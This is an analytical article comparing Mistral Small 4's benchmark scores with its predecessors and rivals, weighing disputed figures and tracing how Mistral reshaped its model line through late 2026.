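LLM Stats' *Gemini 3 Pro vs Mistral Small 4 Comparison* (2026) lists Small 4 at 83.8% on AIME 2025, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 60.0% on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Harsh Mishra (2026), in Analytics Vidhya, gives the same figures for GPQA Diamond and MMMU-Pro, and also reports 78% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and 64% on LiveCodeBench.

For AIME 2025, 83.8% is a safer figure than Mishra's 93%, because Mishra seems to have misread the charts. Mishra's article credits Small 4 with 64% on LiveCodeBench for answers of only 2,100 characters, but VentureBeat gives that length for instruct mode and 18,700 characters for reasoning mode. The 64% must belong with the longer figure, because 18,700 is 21% below the 23,600 characters that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B produced, and Mistral AI puts the reduction at 20%. Mishra seems to have combined the score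 from one mode with the length from the other.

That is far above the first Magistral models. On the Hugging Face page for Magistral Small, Mistral reported 62.8% on AIME 2025 for that model and 65.0% for Magistral Medium. The lead over the last small Magistral, version 1.2, is much narrower. Artificial Analysis measured that model at 80.3%, a difference of about one of the competition's 30 problems.

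Mistral reported 71.2% on GPQA Diamond for Small 4 and 70.1% for Magistral Small 1.2, a difference of only two questions. On LiveCodeBench, Small 4 scored 64%, lower than Magistral Small 1.2's 70.9%. The drop could be real, but LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep adding contest problems, so scores on different versions are not comparable. Magistral's score is for version 5, and neither Mishra nor VentureBeat gives the version for Small 4.

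Mishra reports that Small 4 beat the earlier models Small 3.2 and Medium 3.1 on MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark. A comparison with Pixtral would matter less, because Small 3.1 had already replaced it.

### The same tests for old and new models

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and grades the answers in the same way, so its scores are better suited to comparing Small 4 with its predecessors than figures Mistral published at different times. The scores below are for the tests in use in spring 2026. The Small 4 and Small 3.2 scores come from Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *Mistral Small 3.2*, and the Magistral scores come from the website Design for Online. Both sites credit Artificial Analysis. Dataconomy misplaces the decimal point in some scores, printing 76.9% as "769%", and the table corrects this.

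| Test | What the model has to do | Small 4, instruct (%) | Small 3.2 (%) | Small 4, reasoning (%) | Magistral Small 1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 57.1 | 50.5 | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer expert questions from many fields | 3.7 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| SciCode | write code for laboratory problems | 28.1 | 26.4 | 38.0 | 35.2 |
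| IFBench | obey precise rules about the form of an answer | 32.8 | 33.5 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| AA-LCR | reason over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 21.3 | 17.3 | 44.7 | 16.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | complete technical jobs at a command line | 10.6 | 6.8 | 17.4 | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | help a simulated customer with a phone problem | 18.4 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 27.8 |

With reasoning on, Small 4 beat Magistral Small 1.2 on all seven tests. The lead is small on SciCode and IFBench and very large on long documents. Small 4 and the bigger Magistral Medium 1.2 both scored 27 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' weighted average of its main tests. LLMBase's *Magistral Medium 1.2 vs Magistral Small 1.2* lists the Medium model at 73.9% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below Small 4. Magistral Medium costs 13 times as much per input token and 8 times as much per output token. Small 4 is therefore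 a good replacement for Magistral, though there is some doubt about competition programming.

The results are more mixed in instruct mode, where Small 4 beat Small 3.2 on four tests, lost badly on one, and was about level on the other two. The difference on IFBench is 0.7 points, or about 10 answers out of 1,470, which is too few to mean anything.

Small 4's instruct mode is evidently brief and shows little sign of the reasoning-style verbosity that other laboratories found leaking into the non-reasoning modes of hybrid models. Dataconomy reports that it wrote 3.9 million tokens in the Intelligence Index tests, compared with 4.5 million for Small 3.2, which had no reasoning mode.

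Small 4 has an advantage in this comparison because it stores five times as many parameters as either of the older models. A modest improvement over Small 3.2 could therefore hide a performance loss from merging.

### Worse at tool use with reasoning off

τ²-Bench Telecom simulates a customer-support call. One language model plays the customer and the model under test plays the agent. Both can act, so the agent may have to look up the account itself and then talk the customer through changing a setting on the phone. A program then checks whether, for example, mobile data works again. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 114 tasks three times. At that number of attempts, Small 4 succeeded in 63 of 342 in instruct mode and Small 3.2 in 101.

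The 11-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Three attempts at one task are not fully independent, but even if they count as a single attempt, the difference is about twice its standard error. A copying error is also unlikely, since all four scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 342.

When Artificial Analysis published its results, it listed Mistral's own service as the only place to get the model. Faulty software is therefore a less likely explanation here than it would be in a test on somebody's own machine. Mistral's service could still have had faults, though none is on record.

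The most plausible explanation is that the merged model really was worse at this. That fits Lample's apparent remark that function calling was unfinished at release. Small 4 did much better with reasoning on, succeeding in 141 attempts. It can therefore use the tools but, unlike the hybrid Qwen3-32B, seems to need to plan first.

Instruct mode is the default, so a company that replaced Small 3.2 with Small 4 in a support assistant without changing the setting could get a worse assistant, despite the higher average score. Turning reasoning on would probably fix this, but customers would wait much longer for each reply.

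Reasoning mode might also make the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests, but neither the announcement nor Mistral's model card reports a safety test in either mode.

### No direct comparison with Devstral

Mistral AI usually advertised its coding agents by their scores on SWE-bench Verified. It reported 46.8% for the first Devstral and, in December 2025, 72.2% for the 123B Devstral 2. Aigazine, a news site, gives 68.0% for the 24B Devstral Small 2.

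Mistral's text gives no agentic coding score for Small 4, and none of the people who copied figures from the charts mention one. The only coding test in the three comparisons with competitors is LiveCodeBench, whose short contest problems don't involve agentic coding. There is therefore no direct comparison to support Mistral's claim that Small 4 combines Devstral's abilities with those of its other specialised models.

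The omission is weak evidence that Small 4 did worse than Devstral Small 2. Mistral had published results on this test for each of its coding agents, so it would probably have mentioned a better score. But it may have run out of time, or chosen to advertise a general model on other tests.

Terminal-Bench Hard is the closest substitute among the independent results. Its 44 tasks include modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password and fixing two bugs in the astronomy library Astropy. The model works at a command line for up to 100 rounds and succeeds only if every check passes. Small 4's scores amount to 23 successes in 132 attempts, three per task, with reasoning and 14 without. The corresponding counts are 9 for Small 3.2 and 6 for Magistral Small 1.2.

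Small 4 is thus a better agent than the two predecessors that Mistral had not trained for agentic coding. That is a low bar, and the scores don't show how Small 4 compares with Devstral. Small 4's 17.4% here also can't be compared with Devstral Small 2's 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks differ in kind and difficulty. Anyone who already uses Devstral for work like fixing the web shop's bug would do well to try both models on their own code before switching.

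### Against other companies' models

Mistral claimed that Small 4 with reasoning matched or beat GPT-OSS 120B on all three tests in its charts. VentureBeat noted that two Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku in instruct mode were ahead of Small 4 on LiveCodeBench. The choice of tests was also a little dated, since Artificial Analysis had dropped LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from its index in January 2026, two months before Small 4 came out.

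On the broader index, Small 4 was well behind its closest rivals. Artificial Analysis announced the results in a March 2026 statement, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted on its website. The index figures match Dataconomy's after rounding. All the models in this table have about 120 billion parameters and were tested with reasoning on.

| Test | Small 4 | GPT-OSS 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5 122B |
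|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 27 | 33 | 36 | 42 |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks, Elo) | 871 | 962 | 1,021 | 1,130 |
| MMMU-Pro (images, %) | 57 | no image input | no image input | 75 |
| AA-Omniscience (−100 to 100) | −30 | −50 | −42 | −40 |

Small 4's score of 27 was strong compared with Mistral's other models. Small 3.2 had scored 15, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had scored 23. Small 4 beat Large 3 only with reasoning on, as it scored 19 in instruct mode.

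GDPval-AA consists of office tasks from 44 occupations, in which the model has to produce documents, spreadsheets or diagrams. A judge compares two models' work on the same task, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. Small 4 is rated 871 and Qwen3.5 1,130, which on the usual Elo scale means that the judge would prefer Qwen3.5's work about 82% of the time. Against GPT-OSS, Small 4 would lose about 63% of the time. Small 3.2 is rated 339, which is 532 points below Small 4 and implies that Small 4 would win about 95% of the time. Artificial Analysis also remarks that Small 4 has more than double Small 3.2's rating, but ratios of Elo ratings have no meaning because the zero point is arbitrary.

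Small 4 scored 57% on the image test, one point ahead of Large 3 but 18 points behind Qwen3.5. Its score was close to the 57.9% that Mistral reported for the first Magistral Medium on the standard version of the test, so Small 4 had not moved far beyond what Mistral could do in June 2025. GPT-OSS and Nemotron could not process images at all, so a customer who wants to run a model of this size with image input would have to choose between Small 4 and Qwen3.5. On these scores, Qwen3.5 is the better choice for most purposes.

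Small 4 did best on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. A negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. A model can improve its score by knowing more or by declining to answer more often when it doesn't know. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and 50% incorrectly, and declines the rest, scores −30. One that answers 25% correctly and 75% incorrectly scores −50, although it knows more. Artificial Analysis reports a lower hallucination rate for Small 4 than for its rivals, so a greater tendency to decline questions it can't answer probably explains at least part of its lead. That tendency is useful in an assistant that answers customers' questions unsupervised.

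Vals AI, another independent tester, also ran Small 4 with reasoning on. The model scored 29.07% (±1.60 points) on the company's main index, ranking 34th out of 35 models. It ranked 43rd out of 43 on a second test and 56th out of 61 on a third. These rankings include proprietary models that are probably much larger, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain the last place entirely. Vals AI's *Magistral Small 1.2 (09/2025)* gives that model an average of 62.73%, but over a different set of tests, so the figure does not show that Magistral was better.

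### Long documents: 72% or 45%?

Small 4's reported scores differ more on AA-LCR, the long-document test developed by Artificial Analysis, than on any other test. For reasoning mode, Mistral reports 0.72 (71.2% according to LLM Stats' *AA-LCR*), while Artificial Analysis' own result, as reproduced by Dataconomy, is 44.7%.

For each of the test's 100 questions, the model receives a set of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens, such as several companies' annual reports. It has to combine facts from more than one document, and the answer is never stated outright. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, individual human testers typically got 40–60% of the questions right at the first attempt, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 69%.

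Random variation cannot explain a 27-point gap, because with 100 questions the standard error of a score near 45% is about 5 points, or less if the model gets several attempts at each. The two testers must have done something differently, and there are a few possible explanations.

Grading is perhaps the most likely reason the scores differ. Another language model checks whether each answer matches the official one, and Artificial Analysis used a Qwen3 model for this until August 2026. Mistral does not name its grader. A more lenient grader would raise the scores of every model it graded, so Mistral's chart could still rank the models correctly even if its scores were too high to compare with those published by others.

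In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also corrected errors and ambiguities in the official answers for version 1.1 of the test. According to *AA-LCR v1.1*, the best models now score between 86% and 89%, although much of that rise must come from better models. The faults in the answers would explain the gap only if Mistral had already used corrected answers in March, and there is no sign that it did.

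A third possibility is that the two companies tested different versions of the model. Mistral AI warns that the 4-bit version performs worse on long contexts. If Mistral's paid service used that version while its researchers tested the 8-bit one, Artificial Analysis would have measured a weaker model. But Mistral has not disclosed which precision its service uses, and 27 points would be an unusually large loss from compression alone.

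The 44.7% figure is better for comparing Small 4 with other models, because Artificial Analysis applies the same procedure to all of them. Mistral's figure would also be surprising. It puts Small 4 first among the 13 models listed by LLM Stats, all with scores reported by their own developers, and ahead of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Small 4 ranks far below first on the other independent tests.

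Even at 44.7%, Small 4 handles long documents much better than the models it replaced. Magistral Small 1.2 scored 16.3%, which is unsurprising because Mistral had warned that the first Magistral might lose quality beyond 40,000 tokens. The disagreement also has little effect on the Intelligence Index. AA-LCR had a 6% weight in June 2026, so 27 extra points on the test would add only 1.6 to the index.

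### Are shorter answers worth the lower scores?

Mistral's main selling point against competitors was that Small 4 reached similar scores with shorter outputs. The claim holds up best on LiveCodeBench, where Small 4 scored 64% with less text than GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 63%.

On AA-LCR, the claim depends on the disputed 72%, and answer length has little effect on the cost of such questions anyway. At Small 4's prices, reading 100,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents, while writing an answer of 1,600 characters (about 400 tokens) costs 0.025 cents. Writing nearly four times as much, as the Qwen models did, would raise the total by less than 5%.

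Small 4 with reasoning used about 52 million tokens on the full Intelligence Index, compared with 78 million for GPT-OSS, 91 million for Qwen3.5 and 110 million for Nemotron. It used a third fewer tokens than GPT-OSS but scored 6 points lower, and 43% fewer than Qwen3.5 but scored 15 points lower. For sorting emails or summarising calls, where all four models would usually succeed, the shorter output is nearly pure gain. For a difficult bug it is a poor tradeoff, because a failed attempt wastes a programmer's time, which is worth far more than the tokens.

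GPT-OSS was also running at its "high" setting. Its lower settings produce shorter answers and presumably score lower, but one of them might match Small 4's score with equally short answers. Neither Mistral nor Artificial Analysis' launch statement makes that comparison, so the results show that Small 4's answers are short, but not that it uses tokens more efficiently than GPT-OSS could.

A model that gives brief answers can still be slow and expensive on tasks with many steps. Vals AI recorded an average of 554 seconds and $1.39 per test for Small 4. That amount would pay for 2.3 million output tokens, so most of the cost was probably for input, as the model reread a growing conversation at every step.

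### From 27 to 4 on the same index

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Small 4 with reasoning a score of 4 on the Intelligence Index. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests, not because the model had become worse.

| Period | Index version | Small 4, reasoning | Median of comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2026 | 4.0 | 27 | 15 |
| Autumn 2026 | probably 4.3.2 | 11 | 8 |
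| November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, an undated page in German. It lists version 1.1 of a test called AA-Briefcase, which the company introduced with version 4.3.2 of the index.

No test from version 4.0 remains in its original form in version 5.0.1. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telephone-support and command-line tests with harder ones and dropped IFBench, because the leading models had come to score too high on it to be distinguished. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA and the original Humanity's Last Exam followed in October.

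The removal of GPQA Diamond alone shows how much the scale has changed. That benchmark had a weight of 6% in June, so Small 4's 76.9% on it would have contributed 4.6 points, more than the model's entire score in November.

The newer tests also give less credit for partial success. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model changes the code of real open-source projects and gets zero if it fails any essential check. In AutomationBench-AA, it operates simulated office software and gets zero for a task if it does anything forbidden. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks and makes up 15% of the index, any Elo rating of 500 or below counts as zero. A model that partly completes many tasks can therefore rank near the bottom.

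The scores of 27 and 4 therefore cannot be compared to measure a decline. Comparing Small 4 with other models is more informative. It was 12 points above the median for open models of its size class in the spring and level with it in November. Part of this change comes from the harder tests, which push the scores of all weaker models towards zero and so shrink the differences between them. The gap between Small 4's scores with and without reasoning shrank in the same way, from 8 points in March to about 2 on an intermediate version, for which Artificial Analysis gives 11 with reasoning and an estimated 9 without.

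But companies had also kept releasing better models, and the median covers whichever models are listed at the time. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' new open model Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, so not every small open model scores near zero on the new tests.

The current index also cannot be used to compare Small 4 with the models it replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 3.2* marks that model as deprecated and gives no current index score, and Artificial Analysis has no current score for Magistral Small 1.2. The spring 2026 results are still the best common measure for the three models.

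## What Mistral did with its product line afterwards

By December 2026, Mistral had released two larger models with the same merged design as Small 4 and scheduled its older chat, reasoning and coding models for removal from its paid service. Mistral AI's *Changelog*, which runs to late October, lists no new Magistral, Devstral or Pixtral models after March. The Qwen team had returned to separate instruct and reasoning models two months after reporting on its hybrid, so the fact that Mistral kept the merged design suggests that it was satisfied with it. But Mistral did not use Small 4 to run its own coding product, and it continued to build specialized models for other jobs.

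### The older models leave the paid service

Mistral withdraws a hosted model in two steps. According to Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, customers can still use a *deprecated* model until an announced date, when Mistral *retires* it and requests to it fail. The documentation pages for most of these models give the deprecation date and the replacement. The retirement dates below, and the details for Small 3.2 and Devstral Small 1.1, come from a June 2026 copy of Mistral's table kept by ChangeRadar, a site that tracks changes to AI services.

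| Model | Deprecated | Scheduled retirement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 2 Dec 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Ministral 3 14B |
| Pixtral Large | 27 Feb 2026 | 31 May 2026 | Medium 3.5 |
| Devstral Small 1.1 | 27 Feb 2026 | 31 May 2026 | Small 4 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 27 Feb 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Medium 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Small 4 |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | 30 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Small 4 |
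| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 22 May 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Medium 3.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 22 May 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Medium 3.5 |

Mistral may not have kept to every retirement date. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024) was still labelled "deprecated" in late October, five months after its scheduled retirement, though Mistral may not have updated the label. Retirement affects only the hosted service, so anyone who has downloaded Magistral Small or Devstral Small 2 can keep running it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

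Small 4 clearly replaced Small 3.2 and Magistral Small. It had little to do with the end of Pixtral, although its announcement named Pixtral among the models it unified. Mistral deprecated Pixtral 12B more than three months before Small 4 came out, and Mistral AI's *Pixtral 12B* (2024) names Ministral 3 14B as its replacement.

The entries for Devstral are harder to interpret. Mistral deprecated Devstral Small 2 on 27 February, before Small 4 or Medium 3.5 existed. ChangeRadar's copy from June lists the larger Devstral 2 as the replacement, while Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 2* (2025) now lists Medium 3.5. Mistral may only have updated the entry when Devstral 2 was itself being phased out. Still, Mistral did not name Small 4 either time as the successor to its best small coding model, although it did name it as the replacement for the older Devstral Small 1.1.

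### Medium 3.5 gets the coding product

Mistral Medium 3.5 followed Small 4 by about six weeks. It is dated 29 April 2026 in Mistral's legal register, in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, and 28 April in the changelog. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* calls it the company's "first flagship merged model". The model follows instructions, reasons, writes code and accepts images, and it has the same two reasoning settings as Small 4, "none" and "high".

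Unlike Small 4, Medium 3.5 is a dense model, with 128 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs about 128 GB of memory and Small 4 needs about 119 GB, but Medium 3.5 does about 20 times as much computation per token. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* describes the dense design as a conservative choice, expensive to run but simpler to operate.

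Medium 3.5 replaced Medium 3.1 and Magistral in Le Chat, Mistral's chat application, and Devstral 2 in Vibe, its coding agent. Le Chat and Vibe had therefore relied on separate models for reasoning and coding for six weeks after Mistral told customers they no longer needed to choose. On 28 May, Mistral combined the two products under the name Vibe, with modes for office work, coding and chat. Using one model for both presumably made this easier.

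Small 4 would have been far cheaper to run in Vibe than Devstral 2, since it does about a nineteenth of the computation per token. If Mistral had thought the two coded equally well, it would have had a strong reason to switch in March. Mistral most likely kept Devstral 2 because it thought Small 4 was worse at coding, but it may also have known that Medium 3.5 was nearly ready and preferred to move its users only once. Devstral 2 is also a demanding standard for a model called Small. Mistral's choice for Vibe is much weaker evidence of how Small 4 compares with the 24B Devstral Small 2.

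Even a small difference in quality would justify the larger model for this work. An agent fixing the web shop's bug might read 500,000 tokens in total and write 20,000. At list prices, without discounts for repeated input, that costs about 9 cents with Small 4 and 90 cents with Medium 3.5. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, Medium 3.5 makes up the 81-cent difference by saving the programmer 49 seconds.

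The merged model, Medium 3.5, resolved 77.6% of the 500 coding issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.2% for Devstral 2, a difference of 27 issues. Both figures come from Mistral, which also says Medium 3.5 beats Devstral on every benchmark.

This is the best available comparison between one of Mistral's merged models and a coding specialist. Both are dense and nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the difference, though it might when Small 4 beats a 24B model. However, Medium 3.5 is almost five months newer, and its training probably improved in other ways too. A Devstral 3 trained at the same time might have scored even higher.

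Reasoning may also account for some of the gain. Mistral recommends the "high" reasoning setting for agentic coding with Medium 3.5, whereas it released Devstral 2 when it still kept long reasoning in a separate model, Magistral. If reasoning did help, that would be a point in favour of merging, because a merged model lets the coding agent reason at length. The agent would also write more tokens for each repair.

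Medium 3.5 also seems to have fixed Small 4's trouble with tools. Lample had said in March that a later model would be much better at function calling. Mistral reports that Medium 3.5 scored 91.4% on τ³-Telecom, a successor to the telephone-support test on which Small 4 scored 41.2% with reasoning and 18.4% without. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Decoder reports that Medium 3.5 was far behind Anthropic's Claude models on the banking tasks in the same series.

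### Large 4 drops the "none" setting

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, plus a 1.6-billion-parameter vision encoder. It accepts images but produces only text, as Lample confirmed to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral trained it from scratch rather than averaging the parameters of earlier models, so anything it inherited from Magistral and Devstral must have come through training data, methods or distillation.

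| | Small 4 | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| Parameters (billions) | 119 | 128 | 1,050 |
| Used per token (billions) | 6.5 | 128 | 49 |
| Reasoning settings | none, high | none, high | low, medium, high |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $1.36 / $4.18 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | modified MIT | Mistral's own |

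Large 4 is eight times the size of Medium 3.5 but cheaper, which shows how much a mixture of experts can save. Small 4 is the only one of the three under Apache 2.0. The licence for Medium 3.5 makes exceptions for companies with large revenue. Such a company could freely run Devstral Small 2 on its own machines but may need a separate agreement for Medium 3.5, which Mistral names as the replacement.

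Willison tried the preview and noted that it had the same two settings as the earlier merged models. Mistral then continued reinforcement learning for three weeks and released the improved weights at the end of October. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release on the 29th in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* lists three reasoning modes: "low", which replaces "none" and is for simple tasks; "medium", for everyday tasks; and "high", the default.

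This reverses Small 4's default, which was to answer directly. It also removes the non-reasoning mode, which seems to be the hardest to get right in a hybrid. In controlled experiments at other laboratories, most of the damage from combining the modes appeared when reasoning was off, and Small 4 did worse than its predecessor at tool use in that mode. Mistral does not give this as its reason, but emphasises that Large 4 now reasons with fewer tokens. If a little reasoning uses very few tokens, there is less need for a mode without any.

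Large 4's three reasoning levels also give companies a middle option for moderately difficult questions. With Small 4, they have to pay for full reasoning to get better answers. The application still has to select the level for each request, because Mistral lists no automatic mode for either model.

### The specialists that Mistral kept

Mistral kept specialist models after combining several skills in Small 4. Mistral AI's *Research* now divides the company's work into general-purpose and specialist models. The general-purpose models cover the skills combined in Small 4, which are reasoning, language, images and coding. The specialist models cover documents, audio, robotics and physical simulation.

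Leanstral is the strongest evidence that Mistral was not simply consolidating its models. Mistral built this specialist proof-writing model on the merged Small 4 and released both on the same day. It also lists Small 4 as the base model for Leanstral 1.5.

Mistral hosted Leanstral only briefly. The model was part of Labs, the section of Mistral's service for free, experimental models. On 30 June, Mistral released version 1.5, with better training examples and longer reasoning, and announced that it would retire the model on 30 September. ChangeRadar's table lists no replacement for the first version. Lample's account of maturing skills suggests that proof writing would move into the main models, but Mistral has not announced that it has.

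Mistral has kept audio separate for longer, mainly for the reasons Lample gave in March, cost and readiness. On 20 October, two weeks after the Large 4 preview, it released Voxtral 3, a family of three transcription models and one text-to-speech model. The same day it began selling Voice Agents, a finished product based on its earlier example of chaining three models for spoken conversation. Mistral left audio input out of Small 4 even though it had already combined speech and instruction following in Voxtral Small, a chat model it has had since July 2025.

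Mistral also sells a separate model for reading documents, OCR 4, released on 23 June and updated to version 4.1 in July. Besides the text of a page, the model returns the position of each paragraph and a label such as "table", "caption" or "signature", and it can attach confidence scores. An insurer with a million scanned forms could use it to find every form without a signature and have a person check the uncertain ones. A general model such as Large 4 could perhaps learn to do the same, since Mistral claims that it surpasses even closed frontier models at locating things in images, but an insurer has little reason to pay for a trillion-parameter model for this task.

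Mistral also still sells Codestral, its code completion model, but has not updated it since July 2025. Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, as of summer 2026, lists Codestral with Voxtral and OCR under specialist models, and Magistral and Devstral under legacy models.

Mistral has also added specialized models in new fields. In July it announced Robostral Navigate, an 8B model that steers robots using a single camera, and in August it announced Shieldstral, a 3B model that checks text and images against safety rules. Both are small models for narrow jobs, and customers would rarely want them to hold a conversation or fix code.

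### General model first, specialists afterwards

In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, Mistral AI promises that the model will be the foundation for "a new generation of specialized and optimized Mistral models". The company had also advertised Small 4 as ideal for fine-tuning and specialisation. Mistral plans to train a capable general model first and then derive specialised models from it.

This is less of a change than it sounds, because Mistral had also made Devstral and Magistral Small from a general model, Small 3.1. It then combined their skills in Small 4 and made Leanstral from the result. Mistral seems to be repeating a cycle in which it builds specialists from the main model, adds their useful skills back to it, and builds new specialists from there. That fits Lacroix's description of a "trunk" better than the announcement's promise of an end to switching between models. The division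 of skills between the main model and the specialists changes over time, but there will probably always be some specialists.

A specialist made this way starts with everything the general model can do, so someone training a model to write proofs does not first have to teach it to read code or call tools. The arrangement also suits Mistral's business. The company trained Large 4 with the same tools it sells to customers through Forge, and Franzen reports that Mistral presents Large 4 as a model that companies and governments can customise.

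Fine-tuning does not make a model smaller, however. A specialist fine-tuned from Small 4 still needs about 119 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so running it alongside Small 4 takes twice the memory. With Large 4, each model needs over 1,000 GB. To make a small specialist from a model that large, Mistral would have to use distillation or remove part of the network, as it did when it derived the Ministral 3 models from Small 3.1. "Optimized" may refer to models of this kind.

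As of early December 2026, Mistral had not identified any released model as a descendant of Large 4. Voxtral 3 came out after the preview, but Mistral does not name Large 4 as its base. The model list in Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.1* includes two newer names, Clipstral and Timestral. Timestral makes numerical forecasts and is very unlikely to be a fine-tuned copy of Large 4. Its largest version has only 209 million parameters, about a five-thousandth of Large 4's total. Five weeks is a short time to produce a descendant, though Mistral has had one ready on the first day before, with Leanstral.

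### Users' objections

Some users objected to the name. Willison called Small 4 a "big new release from Mistral today (despite the name)". Lample defended the name by saying it refers to active parameters. That fairly describes the computation, but it doesn't help someone whose graphics card cannot hold the model. People who ran Small 3.2 or Magistral Small on a single consumer card are most affected, because Mistral's named replacement for both is five times as large. They can keep the old weights or try Ministral 3 14B, which is small enough and has a reasoning version, but neither option combines Small 4's skills in one model.

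Medium 3.5's coding scores only partly address Tessl's objection that a dedicated model can be more predictable. They show that a merged model can beat a specialist on average, but not whether it behaves the same way each time, and neither Tessl nor Mistral has published a measurement of that. A merged model does give developers one more setting to get wrong, because Small 4 runs in its weaker mode if they leave out the reasoning setting.

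For a company that uses the hosted service, Mistral's updates may matter more than the choice between merged and dedicated models. Under the current policy, a name such as "mistral-small-latest" points to the newest stable version, so a customer who used it could move from Small 3.2 to Small 4 without changing any code. Mistral recommends naming an exact version to avoid this, but that works only until Mistral retires the version. The policy now promises six months' notice for stable models, though Mistral gave three months for Small 3.2 and ten weeks for Devstral 2. Customers who run the weights themselves can keep either kind of model for as long as they like.
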